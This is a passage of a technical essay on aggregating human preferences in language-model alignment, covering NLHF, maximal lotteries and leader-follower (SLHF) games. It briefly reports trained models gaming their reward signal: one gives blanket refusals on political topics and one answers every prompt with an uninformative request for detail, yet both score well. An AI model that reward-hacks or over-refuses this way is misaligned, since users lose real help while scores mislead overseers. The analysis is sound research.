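Smith consistency alone allows a policy to give a response that every judge considers worse than another. NLHF rules this out when each judge has a complete ranking. Suppose every judge prefers K to L. Then K does at least as well as L against every response, and it beats L. If a policy gives L with positive probability, moving that probability to K produces a policy that beats the original, so the original was not an equilibrium. In the earlier example with three judges and four responses, the equilibrium policy gives K, M and N with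 probability one third each and never gives L, although L is in the Smith set.

### Dividing probability in a cycle

In Population 1, NLHF answers A every time. Population 2 has no winner, so the equilibrium must use all three responses. Write each majority as a margin above one half:

- a = p(A ≻ B) − ½ = 0.20
- b = p(B ≻ C) − ½ = 0.25
- c = p(C ≻ A) − ½ = 0.05

The equilibrium wins at least half the time against each response and exactly half the time against itself. It must therefore win exactly half the time against every response it uses. Against an opponent that always answers A, it gains c whenever it answers C and loses a whenever it answers B, so c·π(C) = a·π(B). Against B, the same reasoning gives a·π(A) = b·π(C). The solution is

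π(A) = b/(a + b + c), π(B) = c/(a + b + c), π(C) = a/(a + b + c),

which gives A a probability of 0.5, B 0.1 and C 0.4.

Each response's probability depends on the margin between the other two. C has the lowest Borda score and 45% of the judges rank it last, but it gets a probability of 0.4 because it is the only response that beats A. If the policy moved 0.2 of probability from C to B, an opponent that always answered A would win 55% of the time. B is useful only against C, and it gets little probability because C beats A only narrowly.

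If π(B) were zero, the policy would be a mixture of A and C, and an opponent that always answered C would beat it, but only by 0.05 times the probability of A. B beats C by 0.25, so a small probability of B is enough to cancel that advantage.

For populations with only these three rankings, the formula for a response's probability simplifies to 1 minus twice the share of judges who rank it second. B is the second choice of 45% of the judges and gets 0.1, while A is the second choice of 25% and gets 0.5. Second places add to a response's Borda score, so the two methods can favour different responses.

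The probabilities can also respond strangely when judges change their minds. Suppose that 10% of the judges move C from last place to first, changing their ranking from ABC to CAB. The shares of ABC, BCA and CAB are now 35%, 30% and 35%, and the equilibrium gives A 0.3, B 0.3 and C 0.4. C's probability hasn't changed, even though these judges moved it up, and B's has tripled, even though they moved it down. The equilibrium probabilities are chosen so that no opponent beats the policy on average, so we shouldn't read them as measures of support.

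Maura-Rivero and colleagues checked some of these predictions by training copies of Gemma 2 2B, a small open model, to name a favourite colour. They generated 2,048 comparisons from each of three simulated populations. They trained one copy with ordinary RLHF and another with self-play preference optimisation, a method from the NLHF family. With Population 1's preferences, the RLHF model named B almost every time and the self-play model named A. When C was removed, both named A. When the preferences formed an evenly balanced cycle, the self-play model named each colour about a third of the time, while the RLHF model settled on one.

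The exact Bradley-Terry rewards in that balanced cycle are equal, so chance differences in the data or the training must have decided RLHF's choice. The experiment shows that training can reach the equilibrium with one prompt and three one-word answers, which is a much easier test than open-ended text.

### Pooled groups, extra judges and exact copies

Maura-Rivero and colleagues recommend maximal lotteries partly for several other properties that voting theorists have proved. Two of these follow directly from the definition of the equilibrium.

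Nash learning satisfies *reinforcement*, meaning that if two groups of judges separately have the same equilibrium π, then π is still an equilibrium when the groups are combined. In each group, π wins at least half the time against every response. Its win rate against any response in the combined group is a weighted average of its rates in the two groups, so it is also at least half. The leximax Copeland rule of Ge and colleagues lacks this property.

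The other is *participation*, meaning that judges don't harm themselves by taking part. Let π be the equilibrium without one judge and π′ the equilibrium with that judge. The other judges, taken together, do not prefer π′ to π, and the full group does not prefer π to π′. Any difference between the two groups' preferences must come from the added judge, who is therefore at least as likely to prefer a response from π′ to one from π as the reverse.

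Adding an exact copy of a response doesn't change the other responses' probabilities under NLHF either. In Population 2, RLHF's top response changed from A to B when developers added C′, a rewording that judges couldn't tell apart from C. Under NLHF, C and C′ have identical win rates against everything, so the equilibrium fixes only their total probability. A still gets 0.5 and B gets 0.1, while the remaining 0.4 can be split between C and C′ in any proportion.

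Maura-Rivero and colleagues also say that maximal lotteries satisfy independence of irrelevant alternatives, a condition from Arrow's impossibility theorem. They credit Brandl and Brandt with proving in 2020 that no other rule for lotteries satisfies a suitable version of Arrow's conditions. In that version, the group's preference between two policies depends only on the responses those policies can give. Adding a response can still change the probabilities of the others. With only A and B available in Population 2, the equilibrium never gives B, which loses to A by 70 to 30. Adding C raises B's probability to 0.1. The colour experiment doesn't test this, because the response it removes is outside the Smith set.

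### Payoffs other than the win rate

Nothing forces developers to use p itself as the payoff. Shi and colleagues replace it with Ψ(p), where Ψ is any function that assigns a number to each probability, and ask which choices preserve the desirable properties. The first player now solves

max_π min_π′ E[Ψ(p(y ≻ y′))],

with y drawn from π and y′ from π′. The two players may no longer be in equivalent positions, so the solution means the first player's policy.

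When there are no ties, this game is Condorcet consistent if and only if

Ψ(t) ≥ Ψ(½) for t ≥ ½, and Ψ(t) < Ψ(½) for t < ½.

This is much weaker than requiring Ψ to increase. Ψ may be lower for a 90% majority than for a 60% majority, provided that both values are at least Ψ(½), the value for a tie. The earlier proof needs little change, because always answering A still guarantees at least Ψ(½), while any other policy scores less than Ψ(½) against an opponent that always answers A.

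The remaining results assume that Ψ is continuous at ½. If the game is Condorcet consistent, every solution mixes responses whenever there is no Condorcet winner if and only if

Ψ(t) + Ψ(1 − t) ≥ 2Ψ(½) for every t.

The game is Smith consistent if and only if the two sides are equal for every t and Ψ(t) < Ψ(½) whenever t < ½. Four payoffs illustrate the differences:

| Payoff Ψ(t) | Ψ(t) + Ψ(1 − t) compared with 2Ψ(½) | Always gives a Condorcet winner | Always mixes when there is none | Stays in the Smith set |
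|---|---|---|---|---|
| t | Equal | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| ln(t/(1 − t)) | Equal | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| t² | At least as large | Yes | Yes | Not always |
| √t | At most as large | Yes | Not always | Not always |

Equality makes the game symmetric. If we subtract Ψ(½) from every payoff, one response gains exactly what the other loses. A policy that plays against a copy of itself therefore scores exactly Ψ(½) in the original payoffs. The proof of Smith consistency used this fact in the step where the opponent copies part of π.

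With t², an uneven contest gives the first player a higher payoff, averaged over who wins, than a tie does. The first player can therefore gain from uneven contests among lower-ranked responses. Suppose the Smith set is a cycle of three responses with two-thirds majorities, and each of them beats every member of a second such cycle by 51 to 49. The solution then gives the second cycle a total probability of about 0.23. With √t, uneven contests give the first player a lower average payoff than ties, so a response that loses narrowly to everything can be the safest choice.

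Log odds qualify because ln(t/(1 − t)) changes sign when the two responses are swapped and is zero at a tie. If the Bradley-Terry model holds, the log odds are r(y) − r(y′). The opponent's choice then has no effect on which policy is best for the first player, and the game reduces to maximising the reward, as in RLHF. Shi and colleagues therefore describe the log-odds game as a natural generalisation of RLHF to preferences that no reward function can represent. But log odds are infinite for unanimous pairs, such as B and C in Population 1, so developers would have to cap them. Estimates from a few judges would often reach the cap by chance.

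Smith consistency doesn't determine the probabilities within a cycle. In Population 2, using log odds as the payoff gives A 0.51, B 0.09 and C 0.39, which is close to ordinary NLHF. If developers first take a majority vote on each pair, so that every win has the same payoff, each response gets one third. This payoff jumps at ½, so it fails the continuity condition, but Shi and colleagues show separately that the method is Smith consistent. None of these three mixtures is better than the others by any of the yardsticks.

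### Preference models that depend on the order of the responses

These theorems also apply to errors in the preference model. Let q(y, y′) be the model's estimate of the probability that a judge prefers y to y′. Shi and colleagues treat q as a distorted version of the true p, which makes it another payoff function. NLHF then remains Condorcet consistent, even if the model is badly wrong about the size of every majority, as long as it scores identical responses at ½ and has q(y, y′) ≥ ½ > q(y′, y) whenever y beats y′.

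Smith consistency also requires q(y, y′) + q(y′, y) = 1. True preferences satisfy this automatically, but a network that takes two responses in sequence can give estimates that depend on their order. Shi and colleagues point out that several preference models in use don't enforce the condition.

Their proof that the condition is necessary uses four responses, and we can apply it to a hypothetical preference model. Let A, B and C form a cycle, and let D lose to all three, which makes D the Condorcet loser. The model gives these estimates:

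| q(row, column) | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.51 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.51 |
| C | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.51 |
| D | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.5 |

The model identifies the majority's choice for every pair. But the two estimates for each pair in the cycle add up to only 0.8, so the first player does badly in those contests overall. Suppose the opponent gives A, B and C with equal probability. Then A, B and C each score (0.5 + 0.6 + 0.2)/3 ≈ 0.43 and D scores 0.49, so any policy that sometimes answers A, B or C scores less than 0.49. Always answering D guarantees 0.49 against any opponent. The first player's only solution is therefore to always answer D, even though D loses to every other response.

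D is a solution whenever the three payoffs within the cycle add up to no more than three times D's payoff. Here the sum is 1.3, and three times D's payoff is 1.47. The model would get a perfect score on a test that only measured how often it identifies the majority's choice.

The asymmetry also undermines the common shortcut of training one policy against itself instead of maintaining a separate large model for each player. Horwitz, Gonzales and colleagues (2026), in *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty*, explain that developers can use this shortcut when the two estimates sum to one. In the example, the two players' best policies are completely different. Training one policy against itself wouldn't remove the problem, because the only policy that is a best response to itself gives D with probability 0.85.

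The repair is simple. Developers can run the model on both orders and use

½[q(y, y′) + 1 − q(y′, y)]

as the estimate. The two estimates then sum to one, and every majority that met the Condorcet condition above stays on the correct side of one half. In the example, wins within the cycle become 0.7, losses become 0.3, and the equilibrium gives A, B and C a third each. The sufficiency proofs use only the direction of each majority and the sum, so they still apply if the model's errors vary from pair to pair. The cost is a second run of the model for each comparison.

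### Random answers

In Population 2, two users who ask the same question have only a 42% chance of getting the same response. This inconsistency would be hard to defend for a question about medical treatment or a company's refund policy. The guarantee also applies only before the model draws its response. If it draws C, 75% of the judges would have preferred B.

The usual reply is that any fixed answer has the same weakness, since in a cycle a majority always prefers some other answer. Randomising at least prevents an opponent from exploiting a known choice, and the policy doesn't randomise when a Condorcet winner exists. I find this convincing as a defence of the policy's average performance, but less convincing for a person who sees one answer and has no opponent. Developers who need one answer can choose a fixed rule for breaking cycles, or use the leader-follower method, which commits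 to a single response.

Liu and colleagues see the mixing as a strength because it can preserve minority preferences instead of collapsing to one response. The examples support only a weak version of this claim. In Population 1, the 40% who rank A last get A every time. In Population 2, B is the first choice of 30% of the judges but appears 10% of the time. Liu and colleagues also give a cycle of four responses in which one gets zero probability, although it beats one of the other three by two to one. The equilibrium probabilities are set so that no response beats the mixture on average, which doesn't ensure that each group gets its preferred response in proportion to its size.

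Horwitz and colleagues object to averaging because NLHF treats two policies with the same average win rate as equally good, even if one occasionally produces a terrible answer. They replace the average with a measure that gives extra weight to bad outcomes, and report better safety results with no statistically significant fall in win rate. This can make a policy more cautious across opponents, prompts or groups of judges, but it can't recover how strongly judges prefer one answer to another, because the comparisons don't record that.

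### No ranking of the other responses

A reward model scores every response, so developers can use it to pick the best of several drafts or to filter training data. NLHF returns only a policy, so pairwise majority consistency, which concerns complete rankings, doesn't directly apply to it.

Ranking responses by how often they beat the equilibrium policy loses information. In Population 1, the equilibrium policy always outputs A, and B and C each beat A 40% of the time, so they tie even though every judge prefers B to C.

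Solving the game repeatedly works better. Developers can find the equilibrium, set aside the responses it gives positive probability, and solve the game again for those that remain. If the majority comparisons form a ranking, each round removes the current Condorcet winner, so the procedure reproduces the ranking. In Population 1 it gives A, then B, then C. If there are cycles, it produces tiers, and never places a response in a higher tier than one from an earlier block. However, the procedure requires many comparisons. Ranking 16 drafts requires estimates for 120 pairs, or 240 runs of the preference model if developers run each pair in both orders, whereas a reward model needs 16 runs.

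### Thin majorities and near-duplicates

The equilibrium can change abruptly when judges are almost evenly split between two options. If 49.9% of judges in Population 2 prefer C to A, and the other two splits stay the same, A is the Condorcet winner and gets all the probability. If 50.1% prefer C to A, there is a cycle, and A's probability falls to 0.55 while C's rises from zero to 0.44. No realistic number of judges could distinguish these two cases reliably. Ma and colleagues prove that a regularised version of the game changes smoothly with the estimated preferences, but their bound weakens as the regularisation does and gives no guarantee without it.

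Near-duplicates can create thin majorities of this kind. Halpern and colleagues expect near-duplicates to become a larger problem for reward learning as models produce more fluent paraphrases. Suppose A beats B by 51 to 49, and developers add A′, a rewording of A. Judges prefer A′ to A by 51 to 49, but the new wording loses a few votes against B, so B beats A′ by 51 to 49. The three responses now form a cycle with equal margins, and B's equilibrium probability rises from zero to one third.

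This is a milder weakness than the one in Bradley-Terry fitting, where a copy can shift the rewards no matter how close it is to the original. If the original game has a unique equilibrium, a sufficiently close copy barely changes the total probability of each substantive answer. This is because small changes in the preferences keep the solution near an equilibrium of the game with an exact copy, and all such equilibria give each answer the same total probability as in the original game. How close the copy must be depends on the size of the majorities. If A beat B by 60 to 40, a rewording of A would have to do more than 10 percentage points worse than A against B before it could create the cycle.

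The split between the copies is still unstable. If 51% of judges prefer C′ to C in Population 2 and treat the two alike against A and B, C′ gets the whole 0.4 and C gets nothing. This is harmless if the two wordings mean the same thing, but it matters if one contains an error that most judges miss, because a 51 to 49 preference is then enough to make the policy choose the flawed version whenever it gives either one.

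## Leader-follower learning: a decisive answer that can be the majority's last choice

NLHF has to mix responses when there is no Condorcet winner, but SLHF always has a solution that gives one fixed response, because its opponent answers second and sees the response it has to beat. SLHF is Condorcet consistent but not Smith consistent. Its fixed response can be one that most judges rank last and that therefore loses to every other response.

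### Who sees what

The Leader, a policy π, reads the prompt and gives a response y. The Follower, a policy ω, reads both the prompt and y and gives a response y′. A judge then picks one of the two. Pásztor and colleagues define the objective as

max_π min_ω E[p(y ≻ y′) + τ_F · KL(ω(·|y) ‖ ω_ref(·|y))] − τ_L · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where the average is over y from π and y′ from ω(·|y). Each player has its own reference penalty. The Follower's has a plus sign because the Follower is minimising.

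The game can be solved backwards. Once y is fixed, the Follower faces the same problem as the second stage of RLHF, with p(y′ ≻ y) as the reward. Its best policy is therefore proportional to ω_ref(y′|y) · exp(p(y′ ≻ y)/τ_F), whatever the Leader's probabilities are. Substituting this policy into the objective gives each possible y the value

v(y) = −τ_F · log E[exp(−p(y ≻ y′)/τ_F)],

with y′ drawn from ω_ref. The Leader's best policy is proportional to π_ref(y) · exp(v(y)/τ_L). The solution is unique when both penalties are positive and the reference policies can produce every response. Pásztor and colleagues' proof of uniqueness leaves the Follower's penalty out of v(y). The conclusion survives, and Formenti, Agrawal and Garg (2026), in *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?*, derive the formula with the penalty included for a general class of such games.

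As τ_F shrinks to zero, v(y) approaches the smallest value of p(y ≻ y′), because the Follower gives whichever response the most judges prefer to y. If the Leader mixes several responses, its payoff is the average of their values, which can't exceed the highest of them. So without penalties there is always a solution in which the Leader gives a single response, although ties can create other solutions.

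Mixing helps in NLHF because the opponent must answer without knowing which response the policy has drawn. SLHF differs only because its Follower sees the Leader's response before answering. Under the more common rules for leader-follower games, the Follower would know only the Leader's probabilities, and the Leader would be solving exactly the NLHF problem.

### The response with the best worst result

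A response's *worst result* is its lowest share of support against any single alternative. When both penalties are zero, the Leader picks the response with the highest worst result, which is the *minimax* or Simpson-Kramer rule from voting theory. Pásztor and colleagues don't draw this connection, but it follows from their objective.

The Follower can repeat the Leader's response, which counts as 0.5, so the Leader's worst result can never exceed 0.5. If there are no ties, only a Condorcet winner reaches that value. When a Condorcet winner exists, the Leader always gives it, and this solution is unique, so SLHF is Condorcet consistent. In Population 1, the Leader answers A, and the Follower can do no better than repeat it.

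In Population 2 the Leader also answers A:

| Leader's response | Result against A | Result against B | Result against C | Worst result | Follower's reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 0.70 | 0.45 | 0.45 | C |
| B | 0.30 | – | 0.75 | 0.30 | A |
| C | 0.55 | 0.25 | – | 0.25 | B |

When preferences in this family of populations form a cycle, each response's lowest win rate against any other response equals the share of judges who rank it first. The Leader therefore gives the favourite of the largest group, as Pásztor and colleagues show.

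If every judge has a complete ranking, the Leader also never gives a response that they all rank below the same alternative, because its worst result would be zero and some other response would do better. Exact copies don't matter either, since judges split evenly between a response and its copy. Adding C′ to Population 2 changed RLHF's answer from A to B, but the Leader still answers A.

The Leader is also less sensitive than NLHF to whether a thin majority completes a cycle. In Population 2, it answers A whether 49.9% or 50.1% of judges prefer C to A, whereas NLHF's probabilities jump between those two cases. But if the three groups are almost equal in size, moving a few judges from one group to another can switch the Leader from always answering A to always answering B.

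Because each response's value depends on a single comparison, one bad estimate can change which response the Leader chooses. Suppose a preference model for Population 1 is correct except that it estimates p(A ≻ C) as 0.3 instead of 0.6. A's worst result is now 0.3 and B's is 0.4, so the Leader always answers B. With the same error, NLHF still gives A a probability of 0.625.

### Committing to the Condorcet loser

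The minimax rule ranks responses only by how badly each one loses its worst comparison, regardless of how many comparisons it loses. A response that narrowly loses every comparison can therefore come first.

Suppose there are 60 judges in three groups of 20. The groups rank A, B and C in the orders ABC, BCA and CAB. In each group, 9 judges put a fourth response, D, above all three, and the other 11 put it below them. The preference function is:

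| p(row ≻ column) | A | B | C | D | Worst result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.55 | 0.33 |
| B | 0.33 | 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.55 | 0.33 |
| C | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.33 |
| D | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.5 | 0.45 |

D loses to every other response and is the last choice of 55% of the judges. But its worst result is better than any other response's worst result, so the Leader always answers D. NLHF gives A, B and C a probability of one third each and never gives D. When all pairs are equally common, RLHF gives D the lowest reward. This calculation applies the published SLHF objective to a new population, and Pásztor and colleagues do not discuss such a case.

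The failure is well known in voting theory. Minimax can elect a Condorcet loser, or a candidate outside a group that a majority of voters prefer to all others. It can also choose the same candidate when every voter's ranking is reversed. The example shows all three failures. If the judges had marked the worse response in each pair instead of the better one, D would be the Condorcet winner, and the Leader would still answer D.

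D can be much less popular than this. With ten responses in the cycle and ten equal groups of judges, each response loses to the one before it by 90 to 10. To be chosen, D then needs only 11% of the judges to put it first, even if the other 89% put it last.

The Leader can choose a response outside the Smith set only if every member of the set loses at least one comparison by a wider margin than that response ever does. Near-identical wordings are unlikely to cause this by themselves, because judges usually split almost evenly between them. It is more likely when 55% of the judges want the same basic answer but disagree strongly about its tone or length, while the other 45% agree on one alternative. The Leader would then give the minority's answer because the majority is divided over how to phrase its own.

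A better preference model wouldn't prevent this. In the example where an order-dependent preference model led NLHF to answer D, averaging the estimates from both orders fixed the problem, but SLHF would still answer D. Its worst result would be 0.49, compared with 0.3 for each of A, B and C. Replacing p with log odds, or any other increasing function of p, doesn't change which response has the highest worst result. If developers took a majority vote on each pair first, every response that loses any comparison would have a worst result of zero, so all four responses in the 60-judge example would be equally good for the Leader.

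Restricting the Leader to the Smith set would fix the failure. Developers could do this by comparing every pair in a short list of drafts, but an open-ended policy has no such list.

### What the Follower does next

A, B and C all beat D by 55 to 45, so the Follower may answer with any of them. If it answers A and then has to keep improving on its last answer, it gives C, then B, then A again, and never returns to D. In this example, a product that showed users only the Follower's responses would stay inside the Smith set.

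The Follower's revisions aren't guaranteed to reach the Smith set. Suppose A, B and C form a cycle with two-thirds majorities, D, E and F form another with 65% majorities, and each of A, B and C beats each of D, E and F by 51% to 49%. The Smith set is then A, B and C. Each of these has a lowest win rate of 33% against any other response, compared with 35% for each of D, E and F, so the Leader chooses from D, E and F. The Follower then picks the response that beats the current one by the most. This is always another of D, E and F, so the revisions never reach the Smith set.

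The Follower can also pass over a Condorcet winner. In Population 1, if another model answers C, the Follower replies with B, which every judge prefers to C, rather than A, which only 60% prefer to C. The Follower needs another revision to reach A.

### Asking again

Pásztor and colleagues see the ability to offer another answer as a main advantage of SLHF. Developers train models on the preferences of a whole population, but each conversation has one user, who may reject an answer and ask for another. The Leader gives the first response, and the Follower gives each later one after reading the response before it. The Follower isn't told why the user rejected that response.

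In the example, users are split equally among three rankings that form a cycle. NLHF draws each response independently with probability one third, so its chance of producing a user's favourite is 1 − (2/3)² = 56% within two tries and 70% within three. The Follower moves around the cycle without repeating a response, which raises these figures to 67% and 100%.

The same calculation for Population 2 gives a similar picture. The last column shows what happens if NLHF's policy simply never repeats a response:

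| Chance that the user's favourite has appeared | Leader, then Follower | NLHF | NLHF without repeats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal groups, 1 try | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Equal groups, 2 tries | 67% | 56% | 67% |
| Equal groups, 3 tries | 100% | 70% | 100% |
| Population 2, 1 try | 45% | 36% | 36% |
| Population 2, 2 tries | 70% | 55% | 69% |
| Population 2, 3 tries | 100% | 67% | 100% |

Most of the advantage therefore comes from avoiding repeats, not from the leader-follower equilibrium. Avoiding repeats is harder with real text, where two differently worded responses may make the same point, and a trained Follower might catch such repeats better than a simple filter. But the example doesn't show that SLHF is the only way to get this benefit.

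The Leader's choice of D is poor when users see only one answer, but it looks better when they can ask again. In the 60-judge example, D is the last choice of 55% of the judges but the first choice of 45%, and no other response is the first choice of more than about 18%. For users who can ask for more, D followed by A, C and B is a reasonable sequence. NLHF would never show them D, however often they asked.

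Refinement does not help the minority when there is a Condorcet winner. In Population 1, the Leader answers A and the Follower repeats it, so the 40% who rank A last never see B.

### Several answers with a guarantee

In *Asymptotic Universal Alignment*, Cai and Zheng (2026) consider a model that gives k responses, from which the user keeps the best. They prove that such a model can always give at least k/(k + 1) of users a response they find at least as good as a rival's single response, whatever the rival's response is. They also prove that no method can guarantee a higher share for every population. The guaranteed share is therefore two-thirds with two responses and 90% with nine.

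The method extends NLHF's game to k + 1 players, each of whom gives one response. A player wins if the user strictly prefers that player's response to all the others. The game has an equilibrium in which all players use the same policy, and by symmetry each wins with probability at most 1/(k + 1). No player can gain by switching policies, so any rival response beats all k independent draws from the equilibrium policy with probability at most 1/(k + 1).

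Cai and Zheng also prove that drawing k responses from NLHF's policy may guarantee barely more than one half, however large k is, because every draw is the same when there is a Condorcet winner. The unpenalised Leader and Follower have the same weakness. If a response beats its rival by 51 to 49, they give that response every time, and 49% of users would still prefer the rival.

For two draws in Population 1, the equilibrium policy answers A with probability 0.55 and B with probability 0.45. Against any single rival response, at least 88% of users like at least one of the two responses as much, compared with 60% if both responses are A. The 40% who rank B first see it at least once about 70% of the time. However, judges would prefer a policy that always answers A to a single draw from this mixture, so developers need to know how many answers users will see. If a policy is trained for k answers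 but used for a smaller number ℓ, Cai and Zheng's guarantee falls to ℓ/(k + 1).

### Experiments with small models

Pásztor and colleagues tested SLHF on HelpSteer2, a dataset of 11,826 dialogues that human annotators scored for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. They trained a separate reward function for each attribute, counting lower complexity and verbosity as better. Each function counted as one vote, and p(y ≻ y′) was the share that scored y at least as high as y′, a setup that often produces cycles.

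They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small open model, with three algorithms: RLOO for RLHF, Nash-MD-PG for NLHF and their own StackelbergGDA for SLHF. After a search over settings, each ran for 1,000 steps with a batch size of 32. In StackelbergGDA, one network acts as both Leader and Follower. As the Follower, it receives the prompt, the first response and an instruction to improve that response.

| Average preference for row over column | Untrained model | RLHF | NLHF | SLHF Leader | SLHF Follower |
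|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | – | 40.7% | 27.9% | 26.6% | 20.0% |
| RLHF | 59.3% | – | 39.3% | 38.7% | 34.4% |
| NLHF | 72.1% | 60.7% | – | 49.7% | 40.6% |
| SLHF Leader | 73.4% | 61.3% | 50.3% | – | 39.5% |
| SLHF Follower | 80.0% | 65.6% | 59.4% | 60.5% | – |

The Leader and NLHF perform about equally well. The Follower beats both, but it reads a complete draft before responding, which gives it extra computation. To check whether any model would benefit from a second attempt, Pásztor and colleagues gave the other models the same instruction. NLHF's revisions of its own responses won 49.3% of the time and RLHF's won 40.3%. The SLHF Follower won 60.6% against its own Leader, 60.0% against NLHF's responses and 80.3% against the untrained model's. Training for revision clearly helps, but the test can't show whether the game itself does, because neither NLHF nor RLHF was trained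 to revise.

SLHF also did less well in comparisons as the models grew. At 1.5 billion parameters, the Leader won only 37.7% of comparisons with NLHF and the Follower won 51.1%. At 3 billion, they won 36.2% and 49.3%. SLHF therefore needed two responses to match NLHF's one. Pásztor and colleagues suggest that a different balance between the roles could narrow the gap at 1.5 billion parameters, and note that the 3-billion-parameter Leader was still improving when training stopped.

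All these percentages come from the preference model that also supplied the training signal, so they measure how well each algorithm optimises that model. A policy that exploits the model's errors would also score well. Those errors are probably common, since the five reward functions agreed with held-out annotations only 59% to 78% of the time.

Pásztor and colleagues report two results that show how misleading the scores can be. The RLHF model collapsed into giving the same refusal to discuss political topics, yet it beat the untrained model 59.3% of the time. It won 89% of comparisons on complexity and 85% on verbosity, but only 32% on helpfulness. One SLHF run at 1.5 billion parameters scored about 85% against its starting model by answering every prompt with a short, uninformative request for more detail. The RLHF baseline was also at a disadvantage because it maximised the average of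 the five rewards, while the test counted how many attributes each response won.

The same caution applies to their test of repeated answers. They picked one attribute at random to play the user, gave each model up to five tries, and kept the response that the attribute's reward function scored highest. The untrained model got the same number of tries. SLHF's preference rate over the untrained model rose from 73.8% with one try to 77.3% with two, then levelled off, ending at 76.5% with five. NLHF's stayed at about 72%, and RLHF's fell from 59.4% to 33.8%. A varied sequence of responses seems to help when users want different things, though the simulated users were the reward functions used in training.

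### An 8-billion-parameter model

A larger experiment used different judges for training and testing. Pásztor and colleagues started from an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model already trained on the Tülu 3 dataset to follow instructions. A 70-billion-parameter critic model compared responses during training. For testing, they used AlpacaEval 2.0, where GPT-4 judges responses, and IFEval, which checks whether a model follows instructions that a program can verify, such as a word limit.

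| Model | AlpacaEval win rate, adjusted for length | AlpacaEval win rate, unadjusted | IFEval accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 8.8% | 14.3% | 67.5% |
| SLHF Leader | 35.0% | 25.6% | 71.7% |
| SLHF Follower | 44.6% | 34.5% | 61.9% |
| DPO from the same start | 33.4% | 40.2% | 75.2% |

These results are better evidence that SLHF training improves a model, because GPT-4 played no part in the training. On AlpacaEval, only the Follower's length-adjusted win rate is substantially higher than DPO's, although Pásztor and colleagues say this of SLHF in general. The Leader's adjusted win rate is less than two points higher than DPO's, and DPO is ahead of both on the unadjusted measure. DPO also learned from responses and feedback from stronger models. The experiment includes no NLHF or RLHF model, so we can't tell from it which solution concept works better at this size.

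GPT-4 prefers the Follower's revisions, but they follow explicit instructions less often. The Follower's IFEval accuracy is almost ten points lower than the Leader's and below the starting model's. The two-step format seems to be the main cause. Even before SLHF training, the starting model's accuracy dropped from 67.5% to 59.9% when it acted as the Follower, perhaps because the context was longer. Pásztor and colleagues report that further reinforcement learning with a verifiable reward can recover the loss. Without that step, a user who asks for exactly 100 words may be better off with the Leader's answer.

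### Other leader-follower games

Several other alignment methods use the name Stackelberg for games with different players, and SLHF's guarantees don't apply to them. In Formenti and colleagues' game, both players are policies, but the payoff is disagreement among five preference models. The Follower is trained to produce responses that make the models disagree, and the Leader to produce responses that don't, so that developers can find comparisons that need human labels. On new prompts, 9.6% of the trained players' comparisons both showed high disagreement and reversed the verdict of a language-model judge, compared with 4.4% for untrained players. The trained Leader also tied with an SLHF Leader, winning 50.7% of direct comparisons, although it was never rewarded for being preferred.

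In *Stackelberg Self-Annotation*, Chu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) set a policy against an adversary that distorts the preference data. The adversary may shift the distribution of reward gaps between chosen and rejected responses by an average distance of up to ε. They claim that the policy's regret, its shortfall from the best possible policy on the distorted data, is at most 2ε. The method assumes the Bradley-Terry model and uses DPO's implied rewards, so it aims for robustness to noisy labels, not the majority's choice. If the gaps can take any value, their formula implies that the adversary lowers every policy's objective by exactly ε, so the best policy is the same as DPO's. That policy answers B in Population 1 if it is unrestricted and all pairs are equally common. Any practical advantage over DPO must come from the algorithm's other features, such as limits on the gaps and the way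 it generates new labels.

*Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026) treats the policy as the leader and the reward model as the follower. Developers often retrain the reward model on the current policy's responses, so the policy influences its own future rewards. Standard training ignores this influence, and the policy can settle into exploiting errors that retraining then reinforces. Gauthier and colleagues add a term to the policy's gradient that accounts for this influence. The policy then gains less from an overrated response, because producing it can lead retraining to correct the error. They claim that this can improve alignment where standard iterative training collapses, and report better responses from a 1-billion-parameter Llama model. The method assumes a single true utility for each response, so it doesn't address how to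 combine the preferences of judges who want different things.

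## When the target is average satisfaction or proportional shares

The response that most judges prefer can have the lower average utility. In Shirali and colleagues' example, a third of the judges get 3 more units of utility from a short summary, y, than from a medium-length one, y′, while the other two-thirds get 1 unit less. On average, y gives 1/3 of a unit more than y′, but it wins only 49.7% of comparisons.

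Without a reference penalty, RLHF, DPO, NLHF and SLHF all select y′, as does any other method that uses only these comparisons and picks the majority's choice.

Tripling a judge's gap from 1 to 3 only raises the chance that they pick the response they prefer from 73% to 95%, so the minority's strong preference counts for too little. Noise in the judges' answers helps, because it lets the strength of a preference affect the result. If judges always picked the response they preferred, y would win just 33% of comparisons, and would still win 33% if the minority gained only 0.01.

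### Why win rates don't identify the average

More comparisons don't solve the problem, because populations with different average gaps can produce the same win rate. Let F be the link function, with F(−t) = 1 − F(t), and let g(t) = F(t) − ½.

If g is linear, so that g(t) = ct, averaging over the judges gives p(y ≻ y′) − ½ = c × (average gap), and the win rate reveals the average. If g is not linear, there are two positive gaps s and t for which g(s)/s and g(t)/t differ. Let a share q of the judges gain s from y and the rest lose t, with q chosen so that q·g(s) = (1 − q)·g(t). The comparisons then split evenly, just as they would if every judge were indifferent. But the average gap is

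q·g(s) · [s/g(s) − t/g(t)],

which is not zero. With the logistic link and gaps of 3 and 1, the even split occurs when 33.8% of the judges are in the first group, and y is then better by 0.35 on average.

### Distortion

In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) measure how much this missing information can reduce average utility. In their model, each judge has a utility between 0 and 1 for every response and prefers x to y with probability σ(β(u(x) − u(y))). The *choice sharpness* β is the same for all judges. A high β means judges nearly always pick the response they like more, even when the difference in utility is small.

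A method's distortion is the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility of the policy the method learns, given unlimited comparisons and the worst possible population. A distortion of 1 means the learned policy achieves the best average utility, while a distortion of 2 means it may achieve only half of that.

The central quantity is

D(β) = (β/2) · (1 + e^(−β))/(1 − e^(−β)),

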